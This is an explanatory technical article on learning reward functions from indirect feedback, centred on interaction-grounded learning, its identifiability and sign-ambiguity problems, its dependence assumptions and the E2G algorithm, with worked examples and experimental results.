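# Learning reward functions from feedback when the reward is never observed

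## Learning a reward that is never recorded

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people value from data that do not state it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, a number that scores each outcome. A video game shows that number on the screen, but most tasks that people care about have no such number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A programmer would have to write "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings. The robot's designers can instead collect indirect evidence, such as a gesture, a brain signal, a choice between two attempts, or a recording of a cook at work. They must then infer a reward function from it.

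### A guessing game without a score

In *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) simulated 666 rounds of a game in which a machine guesses whether a person is thinking of the digit 7, 8 or 9. The machine receives a recording of the person's brain activity, with no labels matching patterns to digits, and displays a guess. The person sees the guess and recognises it as right or wrong. The machine then receives a second recording of the person's brain activity, and nothing else. To simulate the brain activity, they used software that generates fMRI signals (a measure of blood oxygen in the brain) from real human recordings.

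The game has all the parts of the general problem. The first recording is the *context* $x$, which the learner has before it acts. The displayed digit is the *action* $a$, one of $K = 3$ options. The second recording is the *feedback* $y$. The *latent reward* $r$ is 1 if the guess was right and 0 if it was wrong. The feedback depends on $r$, but $r$ itself is never recorded.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context, $\pi(a \mid x)$. Its value $V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r]$ is the average latent reward it earns, which here is just the share of correct guesses; random guessing has a value of 1/3. The learner wants the policy with the highest value and has only triples $(x, a, y)$ to find it with. Two learned functions stand in for the missing number:

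- The *reward decoder* $\psi$ works after the fact. It takes the feedback, and in some methods the action or the context too, and estimates $r$.
- The *reward predictor* $f$ works beforehand. It takes the context and a candidate action and estimates the expected reward, $f(x,a) \approx \mathbb{E}[r \mid x, a]$.

When the person is thinking of 8 and the machine shows 7, a good decoder turns the person's reaction into a value near 0, and a good predictor would have given showing 7 a value near 0 before the person reacted.

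Each function would be easy to train if the other already existed. With neither, the learner has to learn both at once. Another difficulty is that the feedback in this game is a weighted average of the brain's response to seeing the digit and its response to judging it. A 7 and a 9 produce different recordings even when both are wrong, so a decoder that relies on the most obvious difference between recordings may detect digits instead of mistakes.

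*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) named this kind of problem. *Interaction-grounded learning*, or IGL, is a one-step decision problem in which the learner receives a feedback signal of unknown meaning instead of the reward. The paper's algorithm assumes that the feedback reflects only the reward, and it got about 33% of the digits right on the guessing game, which is chance. The 2022 algorithm allows for the trace of the displayed digit in the feedback. It got 89% right with 1% noise in the feedback and 64% with 10% noise. No real person was scanned for this game, so the results show that the reward and the digit can be separated in principle, but they are only weak evidence of how well a working brain implant would do.

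### What the learner finds out after acting

IGL is easiest to understand by comparison with two older problems. In supervised learning, the data include the right answer. In a *contextual bandit*, the learner sees a context, acts, and sees only that action's reward. Suppose again that the person is thinking of 8 and the machine shows 7. The table's last column gives results from a larger digit task that Xie and colleagues used in 2021.

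| Setting | What the learner receives | Accuracy on images of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | The answer, 8, and so the reward of all three actions: 0, 1, 0 | 90.6% |
| Contextual bandit | The reward of showing 7: 0 | 85.6% |
| Interaction-grounded learning | A recording $y$ of unknown meaning | 82.2% |

In the larger task, the context was an image of a handwritten digit, and the learner had to choose which of the ten digits it showed. The feedback was another handwritten digit, a 1 if the answer was correct and a 0 if it was wrong. The learner was not told that a 1 meant a correct answer. After 60,000 rounds of random answers, the IGL method came within about three points of the bandit, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. This was a favourable case because the feedback image showed whether the answer was correct but not which digit the learner had chosen.

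Sorting the feedback images into clusters and calling one cluster "good", without using the interaction, would have worked here, but it fails in ten variants of the task that the same researchers construct. In variant $i$, a correct answer brings up an image of the digit $i$, and a wrong answer brings up any of the other nine digits with equal probability. Random answers are right one time in ten, so they produce all ten digits equally often in every variant, and the feedback images look the same whichever digit means "correct". The learner can tell the variants apart only by relating the feedback to what it did and in which context.

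### Reactions, comparisons and demonstrations

The guessing game produces *reactions*, which are signals that follow a single action, such as a click on a headline. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, list thumbs-up signals, short written comments and the follow-up questions people put to a search assistant. A reaction shows how someone responded to one action, but not what the response means or how the same person would have responded to anything else. Jessica Maghakian and Akanksha Saran, in AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023), point out that a system which treats the click itself as the reward will tend to promote clickbait. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) adds two problems that matter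 for chatbots: selection bias and the lack of definite negatives. A user who does nothing may have disliked the answer or may have just stepped away.

*Comparisons* have an agreed meaning. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each one to two seconds long, and marked which was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. These answers rank the clips but don't record how good either one is. Adding 10 to the reward at every moment of two equally long clips doesn't change which one wins, and one clip can win even if both are dreadful. Even so, according to *WildReward* (2026), the standard practice for language models is to collect large numbers of preference pairs and fit a reward with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a preference depends on the difference in reward.

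*Demonstrations* record what a person did when free to act, but not why. A driver who keeps to the slow lane all the way home might be thinking of safety, fuel or speed cameras, and each of these reasons would call for different driving on another road. Demonstrations also require somebody who can do the task, which Christiano and colleagues note rules out tasks such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very unhuman body.

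There are other kinds, such as ratings on a scale and continuous scores, which *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) lists alongside preferences and demonstrations. Several of them fit one formula. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), following earlier work by Jeon and colleagues, treats a piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options, with probability

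$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta\, r(c)},$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward of the behaviour that the choice stands for and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random; as $\beta$ grows, the best option nearly always wins. A comparison is a choice between two clips, and a demonstration is a series of choices among the available actions. The formula needs a known mapping from each choice to the behaviour it stands for, and a brain signal of unknown meaning comes with no such mapping. That is why reactions need methods of their own.

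### Two ideas for recovering the reward

A *contrastive objective* is a training loss that scores data that occurred together against mismatched or rejected data. In the guessing game, each round in which the machine showed a 7 contains a thought and a reaction. If, among these rounds, only the correctness of the 7 connects the two, one can train a predictor on the thoughts and a decoder on the reactions, pushing their outputs to agree on real pairs. The training must also penalise agreement on pairs made by shuffling the reactions among the rounds, because otherwise both functions could agree perfectly by always outputting 0. The two functions can then agree more on real pairs than on shuffled ones only by tracking whether the 7 was right.

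Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo (2025), in *Self-Calibrating BCIs*, use the same method to find a face that someone has in mind. Their 29 participants held a target face in memory while other faces flashed by and scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). For each candidate target, the program computes how far each displayed face lies from it and trains a model to predict those distances from the EEG. It then retrains the model on shuffled EEG and scores the candidate by the ratio of the two errors. The raw error would be misleading because a candidate that resembles none of the displayed faces lies at nearly the same distance from all of them, so a model can predict those distances accurately without learning anything from the EEG.

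Fitting a reward to comparisons is contrastive in a similar sense, with the rejected clip in the role of the shuffled pair.

A *latent-variable model* explains the data by an unobserved quantity and infers that quantity along with the reward. Suppose half of a chatbot's raters like short answers and half like long ones. A single reward fitted to all of them would give length no weight, even though every rater cares about it. A model with a hidden type for each rater can estimate how well each type explains that person's choices and fit a separate reward for each type. The reward can also be the hidden quantity itself, and Christiano and colleagues describe theirs as a "latent factor" behind human judgements. A latent-variable model specifies what is assumed to exist and leaves the training loss open, so it can be combined with a contrastive loss. The 2022 algorithm for the guessing game does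 this, using the contrastive loss to find a reward that it treats as a hidden state.

### Where the methods came from

The oldest of these approaches learns from demonstrations. In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which is to recover a reward from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Russell published methods for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They identified the main obstacle as "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always in that set, because it makes every behaviour optimal.

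Brain signals differ so much between people that brain–computer interfaces had to be calibrated for each new user, which typically took 30 to 40 minutes for the error signals used here. *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to skip this session. A cursor moved around a grid of 25 squares while the user silently judged whether each move was right or wrong for reaching a chosen square. The program was not told the target or what "wrong" looked like in that user's EEG. Each possible target implies its own labelling of the past moves, and the signals labelled "right" and "wrong" should separate most cleanly under the true target. In 20 runs with four users, the program found the target every time, after 85 moves on average, whereas ordinary calibration takes 300 to 600 examples. Four people is a small sample, and the method needs a finite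 list of targets that includes the true one.

It also fails when two targets mirror each other. The same group's *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* describes a T-shaped maze with a possible goal at each end of the crossbar. While the agent moves only along the crossbar, two opposite hypotheses fit the data equally well. Either the goal is on the left and signal A means "correct", or the goal is on the right and signal A means "wrong". Moves up and down the stem show which hypothesis is right, because the same stem moves are correct under both. This is an early case of the *sign ambiguity*, in which the data fit equally well if good and bad are swapped throughout.

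Learning from comparisons also predates the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which cites work by Wilson, Akrour and others from around 2012. Christiano and colleagues scaled the method up to Atari games and simulated robots, asking for human judgements on less than 1% of the system's interactions. They taught one robot a backflip with about an hour of human time. Xie and colleagues then set out the IGL problem in 2021, motivated by the example of a prosthetic arm, and their 2022 paper cites the brain–computer work of 2014 as an earlier study of the same paradigm. Later papers let the feedback vary from user to user, and in February 2026 Zhang and colleagues extended IGL from single decisions to sequences, such as a conversation in which the user reacts only to the final answer.

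### The order of work

Anyone who uses these methods has to make the same few decisions, which are best made in order. The first is what to assume the data may depend on, because no algorithm is guaranteed to recover the reward without some such assumption. A wrong assumption can prevent learning. In the guessing game, the algorithm that assumed the data did not depend on the displayed digit never did better than chance.

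The assumption guides the choice of objective. If feedback depends on the action as well as the reward, a contrastive loss can compare only rounds that display the same digit, so that the digit's own effect on the feedback is the same in each of them.

The contrastive loss gives a decoder and its exact opposite the same score. In the guessing game, the user can tell them apart with a *baseline policy*, one whose average reward is known in advance to be low or high. Random guessing is right a third of the time, so if the decoder marks two thirds of random guesses as right, it is reversed, and flipping its output corrects it. This check would fail with only two digits, because random guessing would be right half the time and both versions of the decoder would mark half the guesses as right.

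The decoder should be tested before a policy is optimised against it. In the guessing game, one could ask the person for a few dozen rounds whether the guess was correct, and compare the answers with the decoder's output. Maghakian and Saran give an example of an error that such a test might catch. If a decoder has only two categories, "happy" and "unhappy", and classifies rare reactions as happy, it will score a dog's frightened shaking at a lawnmower as happy, and a policy trained on it would learn to seek out lawnmowers.

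Optimisation goes last because a policy that maximises a learned reward will also exploit errors in that reward. Christiano and colleagues instead collected comparisons, refitted the reward and trained the policy all at the same time. They found that fresh comparisons stopped the policy from exploiting such errors, which suggests that testing has to continue for as long as optimisation does.

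## Deciding what the feedback may depend on

Feedback alone never determines a reward. Xie and colleagues gave a short argument for this in 2022. Suppose the reward depends only on the context and the action, and the feedback just repeats them, $y = (x, a)$. Some decoder can then recover the reward perfectly from the feedback. But the learner already had the context and the action, so the feedback doesn't help it distinguish that decoder from a wrong one.

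In the guessing game, this would happen if the second recording showed which digit the person had in mind and which digit was on the screen, but contained no information about the person's judgement. With three digits to think of and three to display, there are nine combinations, each with a reward of 0 or 1, so there are $2^9 = 512$ possible reward functions. One rewards the machine for showing the right digit, another for avoiding it, and another for always showing a 7. All 512 fit the recordings equally well, no matter how long the game goes on. An algorithm that plays well under one of them plays badly under another, and it can't find out which one applies.

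### Mirror-image environments

Even when feedback reflects the reward, the sign ambiguity remains, as Xie and colleagues show with a pair of mirror-image environments. Suppose two people play the guessing game. Anna wants the machine to show the digit she is thinking of, and her brain produces pattern P when it does and pattern Q when it doesn't. Ben wants the machine to avoid his digit, and his brain produces Q when it succeeds and P when it fails. The machine records P from either player when it shows the digit they have in mind and Q otherwise, so the two sets of data are identical even though the rewards are reversed.

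In general, let $R(x,a)$ be the expected reward, $p_1$ the distribution of feedback after a good outcome, and $p_0$ the distribution after a bad one. The learner sees only the mixture

$$P(y \mid x,a) = R(x,a)\,p_1(y) + \bigl(1 - R(x,a)\bigr)\,p_0(y).$$

Replacing $R$ with $1-R$ and swapping $p_1$ with $p_0$ leaves the sum unchanged. (The paper's wording omits the swap, but without it the two environments would produce different feedback.) The learner therefore needs a fact from outside the data, such as that random guessing earns a low average reward.

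### Why clustering is not enough

The digit task has ten variants, each with a different digit meaning "correct" and the other nine meaning "wrong". Random answers produce the same mix of images in all ten, so a method that only sorts the feedback into clusters must build the same decoder for every variant.

The 2021 proof by Xie and colleagues shows that this decoder fails completely in at least one variant. The decoder gives the images of each digit some average score. If the digit 0 has the lowest, then right answers earn that lowest score in the variant where a 0 means "correct". Wrong answers earn the average of the other nine scores, which is higher (unless all ten are equal, which would make the decoder useless). A policy that maximises the decoded reward will then answer wrongly every time, which is worse than guessing.

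Relating the feedback to the contexts and actions solves the problem. In variant 3, a policy that always answers correctly gets a 3 every time, while random answers get a 3 only 10% of the time. No policy can get a 7 more than one time in nine, so the 3 is the digit that depends on how well the learner answers. The 3 could still mean "wrong", but then random answers would be right 90% of the time, and anyone who knows that random answers are usually wrong can rule that out.

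### Four dependence structures

IGL methods avoid the impossibility by assuming some form of *conditional independence*, which means that once certain variables are known, another variable gives no further information about the feedback. In the table, $y \perp x \mid a, r$ means that the context $x$ gives no further information about the feedback $y$ once the action $a$ and the reward $r$ are known.

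| Feedback may depend on | Formal statement | Fitting application | Typical violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | $y \perp x, a \mid r$ | A smart speaker learning one user's ways of showing approval | Brain signals that also reflect what is on the screen |
| Reward and action | $y \perp x \mid a, r$ | A brain implant that displays its guess | Clicks, because some groups of users click more than others |
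| Reward and context | $y \perp a \mid x, r$ | A news feed that knows who is reading | Reading time, because long articles take longer |
| Reward, action and context | No restriction | Copying of chatbot answers | None possible, but no method works in general |

If feedback depends on the *reward only*, everyone who is pleased must react the same way, whoever they are and whatever they saw. In 2021, Xie and colleagues considered this reasonable for the smart speaker but not for EEG, where the signal at one moment resembles the signal just before it. The brain's response to an error also varies with the kind of error. According to *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*, pressing a wrong button produces a negative deflection after about 80 milliseconds and a larger positive one between 200 and 500 milliseconds. When a person learns of the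 mistake from a message on the screen, the main component is a negative deflection at about 250 milliseconds.

If feedback depends on *reward and action*, the action can affect it in any way, but people must react alike when the action and reward are the same. For example, someone thinking of 8 and someone thinking of 9 must react the same way to being shown a 7, so the assumption fails if near misses annoy people less. Another application Xie and colleagues suggest is an eye tracker for people who type with their gaze. When the tracker adjusts its calibration, the user's eyes respond both to the adjustment and to whether it typed the right key.

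Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) introduced the *reward and context* structure for recommender systems in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*. Users may differ in how they express satisfaction through feedback, but each user must express it the same way for all content. The paper cites a study in which older users clicked on more than three times as large a share of recommendations as younger ones, which a model can't accommodate if it assumes all users express satisfaction the same way. It also cites evidence that the time people spend on a page depends on its topic, readability and length as well as on their satisfaction, which counts against the paper's own assumption that each user responds consistently across content.

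Chatbot logs can break all three restrictions. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* observes that users may copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from an open conversation, whether or not they are satisfied. The form of the answer probably matters too, since a block of code is more useful to copy than a piece of advice. If users copy 10% of answers, then, it could be that a tenth of the answers are good and users copy every good one, or that all the answers are good and users copy a tenth of them.

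### What each structure lets the learner compare

The mixture formula shows why the restrictions help. If feedback depends only on the reward, the same $p_1$ and $p_0$ apply in every round, so any difference in feedback between two actions must come from a difference in reward. If feedback depends on the reward and the action, each action has its own pair of distributions, and the learner has to compare contexts in which it took the same action. If feedback depends on the reward and the context, the learner has to compare actions in the same context, or in contexts similar enough for a model to generalise between them. With no restriction, every combination of context and action has its own pair, so the learner has no comparison that isolates the reward.

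These comparisons fail when every action earns the same reward. Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss a conversational system that gets stuck producing poor replies whatever it does. All its actions then draw the same feedback, so the system can't tell from the data whether their reward is high or low. The designer has to supply the value, or the system can't work out whether to steer conversations away from this state.

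The scale of the reward can also be ambiguous. Suppose a reader presses a green button after 80% of sports stories and 20% of political ones. The button may be a perfect sign of satisfaction, in which case the reader likes 80% of the sports stories and 20% of the political ones. Or the reader may like every sports story and no political story, and press the wrong button a fifth of the time. Both explanations rank sport above politics, so the ambiguity does little harm if one code covers both kinds of story. If each kind has its own code, the learner may scale their rewards differently and rank them wrongly. For the reward-and-action structure, Xie and colleagues therefore assume that some decoder recovers the reward of each round without error. Maghakian and colleagues assume the same for reward and context, as do Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded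 Learning with Personalized Reward*. This is a strong assumption for clicks. Maghakian and colleagues themselves cite a study in which news readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time.

Looser assumptions about what the feedback depends on also require more outside knowledge to settle the sign. When feedback depends only on the reward, there is one sign to settle. When it also depends on the action, each action's decoder can be reversed independently, which gives eight combinations in the three-digit game, so Xie and colleagues need a baseline policy for each action. When feedback depends on the context, the decoder can be reversed separately for every user. Zhang and colleagues (2024) handle this by assuming that, in every context, the expected rewards of the $K$ actions sum to at most $\alpha < K/2$ and the best action has an expected reward of at least $\theta >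 \alpha/(K-\alpha)$. For a feed with ten candidate stories and $\alpha = 3$, each user must like at most three of the ten on average, which rules out users who enjoy nearly everything. At least one story must also have a better than 43% chance of pleasing each user.

### What a wrong assumption costs

In *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024) tested the 2021 reward-only method on a digit task with contaminated feedback. They replaced the usual image of a 0 or a 1 with something else in about a tenth of the rounds.

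| Replacement image depends on | Accuracy of the 2021 method |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 82.2% |
| Reward and action | 21.6% |
| Reward and context | 15.4% |
| Reward, action and context | 20.6% |
| Reward only (a letter "t" or "f") | 25.0% |

Violations of the method's assumption don't fully explain the collapse. The first three kinds of contamination violate it, but the letters depend only on whether the answer was right, and accuracy fell almost as far with them. Hu and colleagues point out that contamination makes the feedback for right and wrong answers overlap. That explains the result for the digit replacements, since an image of a 1 can now follow a wrong answer, but not the result for the letters, since a "t" and an "f" identify the outcome as clearly as a 1 and a 0 do. At least part of the problem may be that the 2021 method is hard to train on more varied feedback. Hu and colleagues'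 own method also assumes reward-only feedback, and its accuracy was between 65% and 74% in all four contaminated conditions, so a small violation needn't make a method fail.

Letting the decoder depend on more inputs can also make it less accurate. When Hu and colleagues gave their decoder the context and the action as well as the feedback, its accuracy on clean data fell from 81.6% to 62.5%, though results varied widely between runs. A practitioner should therefore choose the strictest structure that is roughly true of the data, rather than a looser one just to be safe.

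### Feedback that changes as the learner improves

Each of these structures also assumes that the link between reward and feedback stays fixed while the learner changes. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that this assumption fails when people train a learner. Online participants had to teach a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, rating every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The dog's first two walks were bad, alright or good, depending on the group. Its third was always the alright one, which avoided the forbidden squares but took a detour. The first step of that third walk was therefore the same for everyone, and only the dog's earlier walks differed.

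| The dog's earlier walks | Mean rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The bad group differed reliably from the other two, which didn't differ reliably from each other. People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour. For a one-step problem, it is

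$$A^{\pi}(x,a) = R(x,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid x)\,R(x,a').$$

Suppose three actions have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle action gets feedback of about +0.5 when the learner nearly always picks the worst action, but about −0.5 once the learner nearly always picks the best one. Feedback for the best action itself fades to 0 as the learner comes to pick it nearly always. If the learner treats this feedback as a reward, its estimate of the best action's value will fall to 0 too.

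The researchers produced this failure on a robot using TAMER, an earlier method that treats human feedback as a reward to predict. They trained the robot to stay still near a ball, with many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. Shown both objects, it correctly stayed still. They then gave it a single reward for staying, and it drove off, because one reward was less than the many it had learned to expect. They designed this scenario to expose the fault, so it provides little evidence of how often the fault occurs in practice. The problem extends beyond human trainers. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that any signal defined relative to the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

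The IGL guarantees assume that contexts arrive independently of what the learner does. Adding the learner's recent behaviour to the context, to try to restore the fixed link, would violate this assumption because the context would then change whenever the learner improved.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, assume instead that a person's standards hold steady for a few seconds. In ratings from 50 people who watched a program learn three games, they found that the same person often gave similar behaviour very different scores. Their plots can't separate shifting standards from inattention. They compare only clips from the same five seconds and keep the ranking instead of the scores, which helps with shifting standards. If a score is the reward minus the rater's current standard, the standard cancels when one score is subtracted from another given moments later.

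Brain signals have a related problem. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* cites earlier work saying that clear error signals require infrequent errors, and its experiment fixed the error rate at 20%. IGL methods start with random actions, and in the three-digit game two thirds of random guesses are wrong. The signal may therefore be weakest when the learner has to decode it, and a decoder fitted then may not suit later use, when errors are rare.

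### Questions for choosing a structure

1. Could someone who saw only the feedback guess what the system had just done? If so, the feedback may carry the action. One can check this on a few rounds with known rewards: among rounds with the same reward, a classifier should not be able to predict the action from the feedback better than chance. Neuroimaging researchers often estimate the effect of each condition and subtract it, which Xie and colleagues suggested in 2021 as a way to make the reward-only assumption approximately true. Subtracting an average won't help if the displayed digit changes how strongly the person reacts to a mistake.

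2. Would two equally satisfied people leave the same feedback? If not, the context has to include who they are, or at least the traits that affect how they respond. The system must also have tried different actions on each person or on similar people.

3. If the feedback depends on both the action and the person, can the signal be changed? Reading time divided by the usual time for an article of that length depends less on the article, which brings it closer to the reward-and-context structure. If no such correction exists, it is better to collect some explicit ratings than to run an algorithm whose assumption is false.

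4. How often does a random action succeed, and is that true for every action and every user? The answer settles the sign. It also matters whether people can be indifferent. Maghakian and colleagues found that a model with only two reward values sometimes maximised plainly negative signals in real recommendation data. Most users ignore most content, so anger is as rare as delight, and the model couldn't tell them apart. They added a third value for indifference, along with a rule that marks some of the feedback as definitely negative.

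5. Would the same action get the same reaction after the system had improved? If people judge progress, the feedback is closer to an advantage than to a reward, and a decoder fitted to early data will go out of date. Sensors can also shift on the scalp. In either case, the practitioner should collect a few known rewards at several points during training, and refit the decoder when its errors start to grow.

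## Feedback that depends only on the reward

If feedback depends only on the reward, a single decoder works for every context and action. Xie and colleagues built the first IGL algorithm on this assumption in 2021. For example, suppose the person in the guessing game hums after a right guess and clicks their tongue after a wrong one, no matter which digit they had in mind or which digit the machine showed. The machine records the sound but isn't told which sound means "right".

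### Why maximising the decoded reward fails

The decoder $\psi$ turns each sound into a number between 0 and 1. The *decoded value* of a policy is the average of these numbers when the policy chooses the actions, $V(\pi,\psi) = \mathbb{E}[\psi(y)]$. A decoder that outputs 1 for both sounds gives every policy a decoded value of 1, which is the maximum. Searching for the policy and decoder that together have the highest decoded value can therefore return this decoder with any policy.

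Xie and colleagues repaired the plan by subtracting the decoded value of a baseline policy known to do badly:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\psi) = V(\pi,\psi) - V(\pi_{\text{base}},\psi).$$

With three digits, random guessing can serve as the baseline.

| Decoder | Policy | Decoded value of the policy | Decoded value of random guessing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 for both sounds | Any | 1 | 1 | 0 |
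| Outputs 1 for the hum | Always right | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Outputs 1 for the click | Always wrong | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

All three rows tie under the original plan. The subtraction puts the correct solution first and gives the useless decoder nothing.

### Why the difference tracks the true reward

Let $\bar\psi_1$ be the decoder's average output after good outcomes and $\bar\psi_0$ its average output after bad ones. A policy with true value $V(\pi)$ produces a good outcome in that share of rounds, so

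$$V(\pi,\psi) = V(\pi)\,\bar\psi_1 + \bigl(1 - V(\pi)\bigr)\,\bar\psi_0 = \bar\psi_0 + V(\pi)\,(\bar\psi_1 - \bar\psi_0).$$

The same equation holds for the baseline, with the same two averages. Subtracting one from the other cancels $\bar\psi_0$ and leaves

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\psi) = \bigl(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{base}})\bigr)\,\Delta\psi, \qquad \Delta\psi = \bar\psi_1 - \bar\psi_0.$$

The objective therefore equals the true value gap between the policy and the baseline, multiplied by how well the decoder separates good outcomes from bad. The learner can compute the objective from its data even though it never observes either factor.

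The derivation relies on conditional independence to use the same averages for both policies. If people hummed differently at a 7 than at a 9, $\bar\psi_1$ would depend on how often a policy showed each digit, and the terms would no longer cancel.

The decoder doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose a poor microphone means that the best decoder outputs 1 after 90% of right guesses and after 20% of wrong ones. Its separation is 0.7, so every policy's lead over the baseline shrinks by 30%. The policies stay in the same order, but the smaller differences take more data to detect.

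### When the reversed solution ties or wins

The product is also positive when both factors are negative, which happens when a reversed decoder is paired with a policy worse than the baseline. With $K$ options, perfect decoders and random guessing as the baseline, the correct solution scores $1 - 1/K$ and the reversed one $1/K$, or 0.9 and 0.1 for ten digits. With two options both score 1/2, so the objective doesn't distinguish them. If the designer knew of a policy that was wrong three quarters of the time, using it as the baseline would change these scores to 3/4 and 1/4.

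A tie can also arise with three digits. Suppose the recording of the person's thought distinguishes a 7 from the other digits but doesn't distinguish an 8 from a 9. The machine does best by showing 7 for a 7 and 8 for anything else, which is right two thirds of the time and scores $2/3 - 1/3 = 1/3$. It can still be wrong every time, by showing 8 for a 7 and 7 for anything else, and with a reversed decoder that policy also scores 1/3. The tie arises even though the feedback is perfectly clear, because being always wrong requires less information than being always right.

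Xie and colleagues rule out such cases with an identifiability condition. For the best policy $\pi^\star$ and the decoder $\psi^\star$ with the greatest separation, there must be some margin $\eta > 0$ such that

$$\bigl(V(\pi^\star) - V(\pi_{\text{base}})\bigr)\,\Delta\psi^\star \;\ge\; V(\pi_{\text{base}}) + \eta.$$

The baseline's value appears on the right side of the condition because it is the highest score a reversed solution can reach. If a perfect policy exists, the condition requires a separation above 1/2 with three digits, but only above 1/9 with ten. This is stricter than necessary when the learner can also choose the opposite of every decoder, as it could in the paper's experiments. In that case, noise in the feedback lowers the correct and reversed scores in the same proportion, so the correct solution scores higher whenever the best policy is right more than twice as often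 as the baseline.

The same limit lets the user check whether the decoder is reversed. With three digits, no reversed solution can score above 1/3, so a score of 0.5 on plenty of data shows that the decoder is the right way round. The user doesn't need to know any rewards to run this check, but does need to know the baseline's value, and the independence assumption must hold.

### Fitting the policy and decoder together

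The learner collects its data by acting at random and then has to estimate how other policies would have done. It can do so by giving extra weight to the rounds in which the random action happened to match the policy's choice. Over $n$ random rounds, the fit maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(K\,\pi(a_i \mid x_i) - 1\bigr)\,\psi(y_i).$$

In the three-digit game, a matching round has a weight of $+2$ and any other round a weight of $-1$ if the policy is deterministic. Training pushes the decoder to give high outputs to sounds that follow matches and low outputs to the rest. It also pushes the policy towards actions that are followed by high outputs. A slight chance agreement between the two can therefore grow into a strong one, in either the correct or the reversed direction.

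Xie and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. The bound depends on a statistical error that falls as the inverse square root of the number of examples. This error grows slowly with the number of policies and decoders under consideration, and it is larger if the data include few examples of some actions. Once it is below half the margin $\eta$, the shortfall is at most twice the error divided by $\Delta\psi^\star$. With too little data to meet that condition, the bound does not apply, and the fit may be reversed, producing a policy that does the opposite of what the person wants.

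Their online algorithm, *Explore-Exploit Ground learning* (E2G), repeats three steps:

1. Take one random action and store the context, action and feedback.
2. Refit the policy and decoder on all the random rounds so far.
3. Use the fitted policy for a number of rounds, then return to step 1.

The algorithm skips step 3 during a warm-up of about $2K^2/\eta^2$ random rounds, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. With three digits, perfect decoders and a perfect policy, $\eta$ is 1/3, so the warm-up takes about 162 rounds times that factor. With two options, $\eta$ would have to be 0, so the warm-up would never end.

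After the warm-up, the number of rounds in step 3 grows with the square root of the number of random rounds so far. This balances the loss from using the fitted policy against the loss from acting randomly. After $i$ random rounds, the fitted policy loses roughly $1/\sqrt{i}$ per use, so $\sqrt{i}$ uses lose about as much as one random action. The regret, which is the total reward lost compared with the best policy, is therefore proportional to the number of cycles, $m$. Since $m$ cycles cover about $m^{3/2}$ rounds, the regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. The average loss per round shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

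E2G follows the design of epoch-greedy, a contextual bandit algorithm that observes its rewards and has regret of the same order. Hiding the reward adds the warm-up and divides the main term of the regret by the decoder's separation, but the regret still grows with $T$ at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues also reached order $T^{2/3}$ in 2024 for feedback that varies with the context. Their 2026 extension to sequences of decisions has a regret bound of order $T^{3/4}$.

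### The digit experiments

Xie and colleagues ran the ten-digit task 16 times with linear models, and the accuracies given earlier are averages over those runs: 90.6% for supervised learning (standard deviation 1.0 points), 85.6% for the bandit (4.5) and 82.2% for IGL (4.3). Only about 6,000 of the 60,000 random answers would have been correct. Accuracy fell more from supervised learning to the bandit than from the bandit to IGL, so on this task, learning about only one action at a time reduced accuracy more than having the reward hidden in an image.

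They also ran E2G online for 10,000 cycles, the first 4,000 of them as warm-up. After that, they used the fitted policy only two or three times for each random action, so about a quarter of the actions were still random at the end. A smart speaker trained this way would often give its owner useless answers.

These results depended on two repairs to training as well as on the objective. Xie and colleagues report that training was sensitive to its starting point and often settled on the reversed solution, even though that solution scores lower. They therefore restarted training from a new starting point if the score hadn't passed a threshold early on. They also used random answers to check the decoder's sign, and flipped its output if it marked more than half of the feedback on those answers as good. This flip needs only a baseline that is right less than half the time, and it would break the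 tie in the example of the indistinguishable 8 and 9. A faithful reimplementation would include both repairs.

### Making independence the objective

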